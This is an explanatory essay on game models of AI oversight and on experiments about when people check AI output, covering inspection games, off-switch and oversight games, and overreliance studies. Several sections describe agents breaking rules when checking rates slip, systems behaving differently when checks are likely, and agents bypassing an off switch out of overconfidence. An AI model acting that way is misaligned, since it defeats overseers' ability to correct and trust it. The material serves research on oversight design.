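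Showing people information does not always help them. Isa and colleagues' map, which left out the machine's reaction, led people to worse positions at one machine speed. Kopsacheilis (2017), in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, compared people who could see a table of earlier outcomes with people who had to remember them. Without the table, people's searching depended more on how variable a lottery was, whereas with it, the main influence was how many outcomes the table could hold. A display can therefore affect when people stop gathering evidence as well as how they use it.

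A cost can affect a person's decisions even when someone else bears it. Fu and colleagues found this among bargainers when the machine's earnings might go to another participant. The pairs in the spring game might also have spared each other the cost if they had known about it.

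## What do game models of AI oversight assume about the overseer?

An overseer of an AI system weighs a small, certain cost against a large one that may never come. Reading a coding agent's changes takes ten minutes now, while an unread mistake might bring down a website next month. Game models of oversight assign numbers to both costs and assume that she picks the option with the lower expected cost. But the same two numbers can lead to quite different predictions, depending on whether the AI system reacts to checks and whether the overseer can commit to a checking policy in advance.

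### The inspection game

In an inspection game, one player decides whether to pay for a check and the other decides whether to break a rule. Suppose a check costs an overseer 1 and prevents the loss of 20 that an unchecked violation would cause. An AI agent gains 2 from a violation if she doesn't check and loses 8 if she does. (For a software agent, these numbers might stand for rewards and penalties in training.) With the overseer's cost first and the agent's payoff second, the game is:

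| | Agent keeps the rule | Agent breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer checks** | 1, 0 | 1, −8 |
| **Overseer doesn't check** | 0, 0 | 20, 2 |

No pair of fixed actions is a Nash equilibrium. If the overseer always checks, the agent keeps the rule, so she would rather stop checking, and then the agent would rather break it. In equilibrium both players randomise, and each does so at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. If the overseer checks with probability c and the agent breaks the rule with probability v, then

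2(1 − c) − 8c = 0, so c = 0.2, and

1 = 20v, so v = 0.05.

The overseer checks 20 per cent of the time, the agent breaks the rule 5 per cent of the time, and her average cost is 1.

Each player's payoffs appear only in the equation for the other player's behaviour. If a check costs 2 instead of 1, the second equation becomes 2 = 20v, so violations double to 10 per cent, while the overseer still checks 20 per cent of the time. Doubling the agent's penalty to 16 reduces checks to 11 per cent and leaves violations at 5 per cent.

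This result is odd for a theory in which people minimise their own cost. It arises because, if the overseer checked less, the agent would break the rule more often, until checking was worth the money again. Once the agent breaks the rule 5 per cent of the time, every checking rate is equally good for the overseer, as every choice of hand is for the macaques in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium holds only because the agent would exploit a lower rate.

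### Three best responses to the same costs

An overseer who could commit to a checking rate would do much better. If she announced that she would check 21 per cent of the time and the agent believed her, the agent would lose 0.1 on average by breaking the rule, so it would always comply. Her only losses would come from checking, and they would average 0.21 instead of 1. She would be the leader in a Stackelberg game, like the airport whose patrols follow a published probability.

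Once the agent complies, however, the overseer's best response is to stop checking. She therefore has to commit to checking, for example by letting a random number generator pick the cases and having someone else make sure she checks them. She also has to keep to the rate, because if it slips to 19 per cent, an agent that notices will break the rule every time, and her average cost will jump to about 16. Aiming for 30 per cent would cost only 0.30 and would still deter the agent if she skipped up to a third of her checks.

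As in Pita and colleagues' game, a leader needs an even wider margin when the follower makes mistakes. Under quantal response with λ = 1, an agent facing a 21 per cent checking rate would break the rule 48 per cent of the time, at an average cost to the overseer of 7.7. The overseer would do best to check about 65 per cent of the time, which would reduce her average cost to 0.73. This is still below the equilibrium cost of 1, but most of the advantage of commitment is gone.

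If the machine has a fixed error rate and doesn't react to checks at all, the overseer is in the same position as the clerk with the payment forms. She should check only when the error rate times 20 exceeds 1, which means above 5 per cent. Here is how the predictions compare when such a machine errs 6 per cent of the time:

| | Agent reacts, overseer can't commit | Agent reacts, overseer commits | Fixed error rate of 6% |
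|---|---|---|---|
| Share checked when a check costs 1 | 20% | just over 20% | 100% |
| Share checked when a check costs 2 | 20% | just over 20% | 0% |
| Violations or errors when a check costs 1 | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Violations or errors when a check costs 2 | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Overseer's average cost when a check costs 1 | 1 | about 0.2 | 1 |
| Overseer's average cost when a check costs 2 | 2 | about 0.4 | 1.2 |

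An overseer who stops checking when checks become expensive is therefore behaving optimally in the last column but departing from equilibrium in the first. A manager needs to know which kind of system she is overseeing to judge whether she is responding well. A program that misreads one invoice in fifty will do so however often she checks it. A system that was rewarded in training for passing checks, and that can detect when a check is likely, may be closer to the agent in the inspection game.

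An overseer's mistakes also do the least harm under the fixed-rate rule, at least near the threshold. If she believes that a machine with a 6 per cent error rate errs 4 per cent of the time, she stops checking and loses 1.2 instead of 1. The harm is large only when her estimate is far off. If the true rate were 30 per cent, she would lose 6 instead of 1 by acting on the same belief.

### Do inspectors respond to their own costs?

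The inspection game predicts, counterintuitively, that an inspector's own costs don't affect how often she inspects. By the same logic, harsher punishment for theft should reduce inspections but not theft. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this by dividing 196 people into inspectors and "inspectees", who could steal money from each other, and varying the punishment. Harsher punishment reduced both inspections and theft.

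Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Participants first earned their money in a quiz, so there was something to steal. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector paid 5 points to look and received 10 for catching a thief, which puts the equilibrium rate of theft at 5/10, or 50 per cent. The punishment was 6 points in fifteen rounds and 25 in another fifteen, so the predicted inspection rates were 5/6 and 5/25. The observed figures below are the ranges that covered the middle half of the rounds:

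| Order and punishment | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild first: mild | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Mild first: severe | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Severe first: mild | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Severe first: severe | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors adjusted in the right direction but by far too little. They also didn't respond optimally to the thieves they met. When 60 per cent of people steal, an inspection earns 10 × 0.6 − 5, or 1 point on average, so every inspector should inspect. In the sessions that began with mild punishment, about half did. When punishment became severe and theft fell to about 40 per cent, an inspection lost a point on average, yet inspectors still inspected about a third of the time. Thieves didn't respond optimally either. At the observed rates of inspection,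 stealing under severe punishment lost them about 4 points each time, but they still stole in roughly two rounds out of five.

Limited information may explain some of this. Players met new partners every round and learned only what those partners had done, so each had a small and noisy sample of how others behaved. Rauhut and Junker tried to separate the effect of limited information from that of poor decisions by simulating two kinds of player. One kind misjudged how often the others stole or inspected but then chose correctly given that estimate, and the other chose partly at random. No amount of misjudgement reproduced the observed rates, but players whose choices were about half random came close. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters theft because people are imperfectly rational. They acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they assumed, so the figure of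 one half shouldn't be taken literally.

That experiment did not vary the inspectors' own incentives. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) did, with 200 new participants. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the equilibrium predicts. But inspectors also responded to those incentives by inspecting more often, whereas the equilibrium predicts no change in the inspection rate.

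Noisy choice is enough to produce this pattern. If both players in the AI example follow quantal response with λ = 1, doubling the cost of a check lowers the checking rate from 50 to 44 per cent and raises the violation rate from 5 to 9 per cent. The overseer's costs still affect the agent's violation rate nearly as strongly as in the exact equilibrium, but they now also affect her own checking rate.

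The effect of a fine or bonus can depend as much on who collects or pays it as on its size. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compares fines for people caught breaking a rule in an inspection with bonuses for people found following it. If the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses, standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. In the AI example, a fine of 5 paid to the overseer makes checking more attractive and cuts violations from 5 to 4 per cent. A bonus of 1 that she pays whenever a check finds nothing wrong makes checking less attractive and raises violations from 5 to 9.5 per cent. In the paper's experiment, fines did deter violations.

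These experiments support the theory's prediction that one side's incentives change the other side's behaviour. They give much less support to its prediction that an overseer will keep checking at the same rate when checks cost more. A firm that makes checks cheaper can probably expect more checks as well as fewer violations, although the inspectors in these studies were watching people rather than machines.

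### Letting a person switch the machine off

The inspection game treats the agent as an opponent. Researchers use another group of models to study when an agent that wants what the overseer wants will let her stop it. The simplest of these is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. According to *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), its main result is that an agent will permit intervention only if it is uncertain about its own utility function and treats the human's decision as information about that function.

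Suppose an agent is considering an action that is worth 10 to a person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 1 on average (7 − 6). If the agent waits for her decision and she always knows which case it is, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Waiting for a person who never errs can't be worse than acting at once, because she blocks an action only when it would leave her worse off.

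The argument depends more than most on the human choosing optimally, because her choice is the agent's evidence. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e, which is better than acting as long as she errs less than 46 per cent of the time. This margin for error is large, but it shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident that the action is good. The limit is 9.5 per cent if the action is good with probability 0.95, and 2 per cent if the probability is 0.99.

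It doesn't help much if the overseer makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. With quantal response and λ = 0.2, she would allow the bad action less than 2 per cent of the time but block the good one 12 per cent of the time. An agent that is 95 per cent sure its action is good would then expect to gain 8.35 by waiting for her decision and 8.5 by acting, because it would lose more when she blocked good actions than it would save when she blocked bad ones.

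The conclusion that a well-meaning agent should accept an off switch therefore holds when the overseer makes mistakes only if the agent is unsure enough of its own judgment. An overconfident agent would bypass a person who was right to stop it, because it would calculate that doing so helped her.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

The basic off-switch game has only one decision and doesn't count the time that asking takes from the human. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game runs over many steps and adds a penalty for using human attention. At each step, a trained system that the players can't alter proposes an action. The AI player chooses whether to "play", which carries out the proposal, or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". She can replace the proposed action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees, whereas the inspector can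 check an agent without being invited.

In the version they study most, both players share one cost, which charges for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. Overman and Bayati tried it in a grid world called Lavaland, where an unsafe action costs 50 and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If the system proposes a step into lava, and a correction always avoids it, the cost to both players from that step is:

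| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | 50 | 50.1 |
| **AI asks** | 50.1 | 0.2 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the AI asks and the human oversees. In the other, the AI plays and the human trusts, because neither can prevent the accident (walking into lava) alone, and asking without oversight or overseeing without being asked only adds a penalty of 0.1. The accident can therefore happen even when both players respond optimally, and increasing the penalty for it doesn't remove the second equilibrium.

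Overman and Bayati prove that if some pair of policies is safe, there is a safe equilibrium with as little oversight as possible. They define it as an equilibrium among safe policies, where neither player, acting alone, can cut the cost of oversight without creating a risk. They also cite a proof that players who learn independently in such games will reach some Nash equilibrium, but neither result shows that they will reach the safe one.

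In practice, a little randomness helps the players learn to combine asking with overseeing. Asking is worthwhile if the human oversees more than 0.2 per cent of the time (50 × 0.002 = 0.1), and overseeing is worthwhile if the AI asks that often. In Lavaland, both players began by intervening in about half of all steps, so they had many chances to discover that the combination works. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the players ended up intervening in 28 per cent of steps.

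Overman and Bayati's best-known guarantee is that if the AI benefits from switching from asking to playing at some step, the human's total payoff doesn't fall. They prove it for potential games, in which a single function changes by the same amount as the payoff of any player who changes policy alone. When the AI gains by no longer asking, this function therefore rises. The human's payoff is the function plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy, so her payoff can't fall as long as that term doesn't fall when the AI asks less. Overman and Bayati assume that it doesn't, since being asked is a burden.

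This guarantee doesn't require the human to optimise, since it holds for any policy she follows, including a bad one. But it is limited because it only compares playing with asking the same person. If she ignores every request, playing leaves her with one fewer request to deal with, but the accident happens either way.

The safe equilibrium depends on the overseer responding to requests. If she fails to respond to one request in a hundred, asking is still clearly right, since its average cost is 0.7, compared with 50 for not asking. But accidents become possible, and a journey with three dangerous steps would end in lava about 3 per cent of the time. Overman and Bayati's bound on how much oversight can harm the task also assumes that each correction is nearly as good as the system's own proposal. An overseer who doesn't understand the task might not make corrections that good.

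The models allow for some disagreement between the players. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose no more than 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains by playing, where γ is the discount factor, the share of its weight a reward keeps for each step of delay. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40, nearly as large as the loss from an accident. In a long task, a private burden as small as the tiredness of answering questions could therefore remove most of the protection this limit provides.

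No person took part in the experiments. In a second test, two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned to play the AI and the human in 114 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 new tasks, the AI asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and the "human" oversaw at 99.8 per cent of them. Both rates were below 4 per cent at safe steps. This shows that two models can learn the safe equilibrium when training rewards them for it, but not that a person would. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

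### When only the machine knows of the danger

Both players in the Oversight Game know what state they are in. In Tong's (2026) *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, only the AI knows whether its proposal is dangerous, and only the human knows how much she values each outcome. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor.

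The grab is worth 430 to her if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard. Her expected payoff from letting it go ahead is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

She therefore decides to trust the robot even if it asks. The robot can predict that asking, which costs 100, would achieve nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the stack comes down.

The operator calculates correctly from her belief about the rack, but she wrongly treats a question from the robot as uninformative. Her decision takes effect only when the robot asks, so she should base it on what she would believe about the rack in that case. If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a question raises the chance of a hazard from 30 per cent to certainty, and she should stop the grab.

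The robot doesn't know the operator's priorities and puts the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grab at one half. Even so, they gain 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96 on average, by agreeing that a question means danger. Tong calls an operator who ignores this information "myopic". She oversees only if she already thinks a hazard is more than 34 per cent likely. If the robot's questions are credible, her initial estimate no longer matters, and asking is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 12 per cent chance that she would want to stop a hazard.

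The agreement holds even with a fair amount of error. If she is that kind of person but sometimes fails to react, asking is still worthwhile as long as she stops the robot at least 24 per cent of the time. The robot can also raise false alarms. Her estimate starts only a few points below the level at which she would intervene, so a question still gives her enough reason to stop the robot unless it asks about more than 84 per cent of its safe proposals. Both figures follow from Tong's numbers. The model does, however, require her to understand that a question is evidence.

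Repetition can teach her that, but it may take an accident. A hazardous grab drops something 90 per cent of the time and a safe one never does, so one accident will usually convince her. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking whenever it sees a hazard. Tong considers an operator who ignores the first question but takes it into account from the next round onwards. Asking is then better than never asking if the chance that she would stop a hazard is above 12 per cent divided by the discount factor. That threshold is 13 per cent when payoffs count for 90 per cent as much with each future round. Both methods depend on her drawing the right lesson, and Tong's analysis assumes that she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

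Overman and Bayati report that, in a 2025 extension of the off-switch game, Garber and colleagues found that private information can also lead a well-meaning agent to avoid its off switch. An overseer who reasons perfectly from what she can see may still block an action that only the agent knows to be safe. An agent that expects this has a reason not to wait for her decision, so her ignorance affects the agent much as a mistake would.

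### Learning from a mistaken evaluator

People also oversee AI systems by rating their behaviour, and developers use the ratings in training. A mistaken rating can then teach the system behaviour that only looks good. In one early case, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because they believed the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose correcting such errors by modelling what the evaluator believes. If a developer knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, her approval is evidence that she wants the hand to grasp it, and training can reward grasping.

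In the model, each piece of behaviour has features, and the overseer attaches a value to each feature. The true worth of the behaviour is the sum of those values, weighted by the features it really has. The overseer's rating is the same sum, weighted by the features she believes it has.

Suppose an overseer rates behavior on two features, grasping the ball and scratching the table. She gives 10 to a clean grasp and 4 to a grasp with a scratch that she notices. A developer who knows what she believed can infer that she values a grasp at 10 and a scratch at −6. If she later gives 10 to a grasp whose scratch was hidden from the camera, the developer can correct that rating to 4.

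If she never notices a scratch, her ratings fit any value for scratches, from harmless to disastrous, and more ratings of the same kind won't help. Lang and Forré call what the ratings leave undetermined the "ambiguity", and call a belief model "complete" when there is none. One sufficient condition is that every combination of features that really occurs can be produced by adding and subtracting combinations she believes she has seen. She can be wrong about many videos without causing trouble, provided the developer knows how she is wrong.

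Lang and Forré thus allow the overseer to see the situation incorrectly, but they still assume that she responds to her beliefs without error. In the main theory, her rating is exactly the sum that her values and beliefs imply. Errors in the rating would carry over into the estimated values and can grow larger. If she believed that the second video showed only a tenth of a scratch, the developer would have to multiply the difference between the two ratings by ten, so an error of one point in a rating would shift the estimated value of a scratch by ten.

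The developer also needs to know the overseer's beliefs. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify these precisely, but show that a broader model of them is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building such models from large AI systems trained on general data. This is still only a proposal, and it would make the correction of human errors depend on another AI system's model of what people believe.

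## Do people check AI output when checking is worth its cost?

No person played the overseer in Overman and Bayati's experiments, and Tong's operator is a set of equations. Other researchers have watched real people decide whether to check what an AI system gives them. To judge those decisions, we first need to know what a check is worth. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds and fixes an error, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of the check in time and effort. A person who minimises her cost should check when

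p × d × L > c.

For the clerk with the payment forms, p was 1/50, d was 1 and L was 150 points, so each check saved 3 points on average and cost 2.

People with different stakes should check the same system at different rates. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) gives a numerical example in which some users gain 1 from a correct answer and lose 1.5 from a hallucinated (invented) one, while others gain 3 and lose 10. Replacing a hallucinated answer with a correct one is therefore worth 2.5 to the first group and 13 to the second. If a fifth of the answers are hallucinated, a check that always makes this replacement is worth an average of 0.5 per answer to the first group and 2.6 to the second. If each check costs 1, only the second group should check.

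Experiments can test whether people check more when errors become more likely or more serious, or when checking costs less. They can also test whether people check as much as they should under the rule, but this is harder because the experimenter has to put a number on everything in the formula, including the person's effort.

People's own accounts fit quite well with the prediction that they check more when checking is more worthwhile. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported being more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when the answer was harder to judge from existing knowledge and when it seemed illogical. Users of AI agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. In a United States survey of 1,503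 people, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues found that many reported checking AI output (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026).

But these are self-reports, and they are not always so clear. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 per cent of survey respondents said that high stakes prompted them to double-check. On average, though, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they skip fact-checking unless something looks obviously false.

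### Making checks cheaper or more valuable

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied both the effort of checking an AI's answer and the benefit of doing so. Their 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Participants first practised with feedback, which let them see that the AI made mistakes, and then worked without feedback.

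Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. In some conditions, the AI also showed a path through the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

| What changed | Effect on checking | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Maze grew from 10×10 to 25×25, with no path shown | Harder | Rose |
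| Path drawn on a 10×10 or 25×25 maze | Slightly easier | No clear change |
| Path drawn on a 50×50 maze | Much easier | Fell |
| Path written out ("left, up, right") instead of drawn | Harder | Rose |
| Path turned blue after crossing a wall | Almost effortless | Fell to zero |
| Bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 to 50 cents | More valuable | Fell |

The zero comes from only 15 people, but the pattern is consistent. It helps explain why earlier studies found that explanations don't reduce overreliance. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have no new reason to check.

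It is harder to say whether they checked as much as they should have. Someone who always accepts the suggestion is right 80 per cent of the time, so solving the maze herself can raise her chance of the bonus by at most 20 percentage points. With a 50-cent bonus, that is worth at most 10 cents. The basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so at that rate she should spend no more than half a minute on the maze. With a one-cent bonus, she should spend no more than about half a second. In the studies without a bonus, people had no financial reason to check, so those who did must have wanted to do well or enjoyed the mazes, as a few of them said.

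Making checks easier seems to have had more effect than increasing the reward for them. The published estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the fiftyfold increase in the bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5, while drawing the path cut them by a factor of about 12. These explanations were perfect, because a wrong answer always came with a visible fault, so the result may not mean that designers of real systems should choose clear explanations over bonuses. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't offer such explanations, and that people may behave differently when the stakes are high.

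### Is it a mistake to relax when the AI is good?

As an AI system improves, p falls and so does the value of checking. A cost-minimising person should then put in less effort, and the combined human-AI result can get worse.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, built a formal model of this and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés, and a random subset of the recruiters received an algorithm's recommendations. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, according to Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the lower-quality AI.

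Collins asks whether it might be better for people not to check an algorithm's work carefully. In an invented example, one algorithm judges 75 of 100 résumés correctly and another judges 85 correctly. Careful reading corrects half of an algorithm's mistakes, but the recruiter finds reading all 100 worth the effort only if it adds more than 10 correct answers. Reading is therefore worthwhile with the first algorithm, where it adds 12.5 correct answers on average, but not with the second, where it adds 7.5.

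| | Weaker algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without reading | 75 | 85 |
| Correct with careful reading | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Gain from reading | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Is reading worth an effort of 10? | Yes | No |
| Correct in the end | 87.5 | 85 |
| Correct answers minus effort | 77.5 | 85 |

The better algorithm leads to more mistakes, even though the recruiter responds optimally to both algorithms. The outcome is still better overall if her effort is counted. The firm may disagree, because it is harmed by the extra mistakes and doesn't benefit from the effort she saves.

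The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the recruiters chose badly. A team that did worse than its algorithm alone would be stronger evidence, since copying the algorithm takes no effort. Saving effort can also be short-sighted. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI did not improve over time, while those with the weaker one did. An employer who needs skilled recruiters next year should care about that, but people hired for a single experiment have little reason to.

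### Misjudging the AI, or misjudging oneself

A person who checks too little may overestimate the AI's accuracy, or she may know its accuracy and still choose badly. She may also misjudge her own ability, which affects how much she thinks a second opinion is worth.

In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, radiologists made two errors when combining an AI system's predictions with their own judgment. Compared with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, they gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they ignored the overlap between the two. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the researchers' summary of these errors.

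For example, suppose that disease and no disease are equally likely at first. A radiologist's own reading alone would put the odds of disease at 2 to 1, and the AI's alone would put them at 1 to 4. If the two readings are independent, the combined odds should be 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 2, which is a 33 per cent chance of disease. If she gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, the factor of 1/4 becomes 1/2 and she arrives at 50 per cent.

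Suppose both readings put the odds at four to one in favour of disease. If the readings are independent, she should put the odds at sixteen to one, or 94 per cent. But if the AI's reading is based only on the same shadow she saw, its agreement adds no information and she should stay at 80 per cent. Someone who ignores this overlap will be too confident when the readings agree, which is when she sees no reason to look again.

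*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people doing online fact-checking also responded too weakly to AI predictions. The paper attributes this more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to a lack of confidence in the AI. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. This is the right direction if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, because checking a prediction made with 98 per cent confidence would then correct an error at most one time in fifty.

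People can rely too much on AI in mazes and too little on it in radiology and fact-checking, because the two findings use different measures. Overreliance covers only cases where the AI is wrong, while Agarwal and his co-authors measured how far people moved towards the AI across all cases. The same person could skip the work of forming a careful view of her own and then give too much weight to her hasty one.

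Confidence in one's own judgment seems to affect checking more generally. *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN* (Buchanan, 2023) describes an experiment in which readers judged the accuracy of paragraphs written by people or by ChatGPT and could pay for a fact-check. Labels naming the author made readers less confident in their ratings and more willing to pay. This effect did not depend on whether they trusted people more than AI, so a measure of trust in AI would not have explained it.

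In both Agarwal studies, the best arrangement mostly avoided asking people to combine their own judgment with the AI's prediction. In radiology, it assigned most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by AI. In fact-checking, it automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people that prediction added almost no benefit beyond automating the confident cases.

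### Money at stake and bad advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that a language model would get wrong. The 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on them.

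In one of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. They also rated their confidence on every question:

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

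The stakes improved people's decisions. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and were right more often. But people with AI still did poorly, losing about 6 cents a question, because 17 per cent of answers were correct and almost nobody declined to answer. They could have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" every time.

Their confidence suggests where the error lay. Under these stakes, answering pays if the chance of being right is above one half. If we read an average confidence of 73.5 as a probability, people with AI expected to gain about 5 cents by answering. Their choices fitted their beliefs, but their beliefs were wrong. People without AI had an average confidence of only 37.7 and still answered about four questions in five, so on average they chose worse given what they believed. (Averages can hide a lot, since they may have been sure about some questions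 and clueless about others.)

The belief was reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models would expect good advice and, like the clerk who had seen weeks of correct forms, would apply that expectation to cases where it doesn't hold.

People may forget a rule about money that they read only once. In the next experiment, a reminder of the stakes before every question raised the share who declined from 2 to 8 per cent with AI available and from 32 to 41 per cent without it. When the AI's advice appeared automatically instead of on request, the stakes raised this share from 1 to 7 per cent.

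In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave secretly varied the accuracy of an AI assistant on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants chose to consult the assistant on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. By those figures, access helps as long as the AI is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, since 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625, so using the assistant is a good policy with most current systems. But people lacked a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and payment and feedback on each puzzle did not remove the problem.

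### Checking the right answers, in the right way

A person who knows only that the AI is wrong one time in ten can only check every answer, check none, or pick some at random. She can do better if she has some indication of which answers are doubtful.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. When participants saw uncertainty for the whole answer, 51 per cent reported searching the internet when the answer was wrong and 40 per cent when it was right. When they saw it for each relation the answer asserted, they clicked on links in 20 per cent of wrong cases and 12 per cent of right ones. They checked right and wrong answers about equally when they saw no uncertainty or saw it for each token (a word or part of a word).

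Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on how likely it is to find the error. Suppose an agent's code has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that would cost 100. Running the program to see whether it starts costs 2 and finds one such fault in ten, so it saves 1 on average. Writing a test aimed at the likely fault costs 5 and finds eight in ten, so it saves 8. Compared with not checking, the quick check leaves the overseer 1 worse off on average, and the targeted test leaves her 3 better off. The quick check may also make her feel that she has checked enough.

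*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed faults that caused no visible trouble, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a fault. Similarly, one person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described asking an agent to build something, trying a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. An experiment that only counts checks would therefore record people as careful if they checked often but badly.

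Noticing an AI error can lead people to check more, though perhaps not for long. Repeated success made the people in *Looks Fine to Me* see less value in checking. One of them had relaxed until an AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". This correction depends on a rare error occurring and someone noticing it.

### Whose loss is it?

The person who decides whether to check rarely bears the whole loss from an error. Suppose a fault has a 1 per cent chance of costing a firm £10,000, and finding it takes £20 of an engineer's time. The check is worth £100 to the firm. If the worst the engineer faces is embarrassment that she would pay £500 to avoid, the check is worth £5 to her. If she counts the £20 of effort as her own cost, her best response is to skip the check, even though it is worth five times its cost to the firm.

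*AI Debt* (2026), a preprint without peer review, argues that judges, teachers, managers and colleagues often have to correct AI output that others checked poorly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes overreliance partly to incentives, since accepting AI advice is effortless and thinking independently is not. On this view, telling people to be more careful won't help much unless the consequences they face for carelessness also change.

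Professional tennis shows how personal consequences can change which mistakes people make. From 2006, players could challenge a line call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, could overrule the officials on a screen in the stadium. Although the machine was checking people here, the officials, like many overseers, had to choose between two kinds of error with different consequences for themselves.

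When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the reversal usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call interrupts the rally, so after a reversal the chair umpire must decide whether to award the challenger the point or have it replayed, and the players may argue about that too. An official who dislikes public arguments therefore has a reason to call doubtful balls "in".

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024; latest version November 2026) compared 109 men's matches before machine review was introduced with 589 after. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. For balls up to 20 millimetres in, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Knowing that a machine would catch their errors did not make the officials careless. Within 100 millimetres of the line, their overall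 error rate was 1.1 points lower with review, though this could be due to chance.

Officials seem to have minded a reversed "out" call more than a reversed "in" call. Hawk-Eye reversed 34 per cent of mistaken "in" calls near the line and 22 per cent of mistaken "out" calls, so an official who only wanted to be overruled less often would have leaned towards "out". Officials instead leaned towards "in", which makes sense if a reversed "out" call is at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as a reversed "in" call (34 divided by 22). They also changed more after a reversed "out" call than after a reversed "in" call in the same match, as one would expect if they minded it more.

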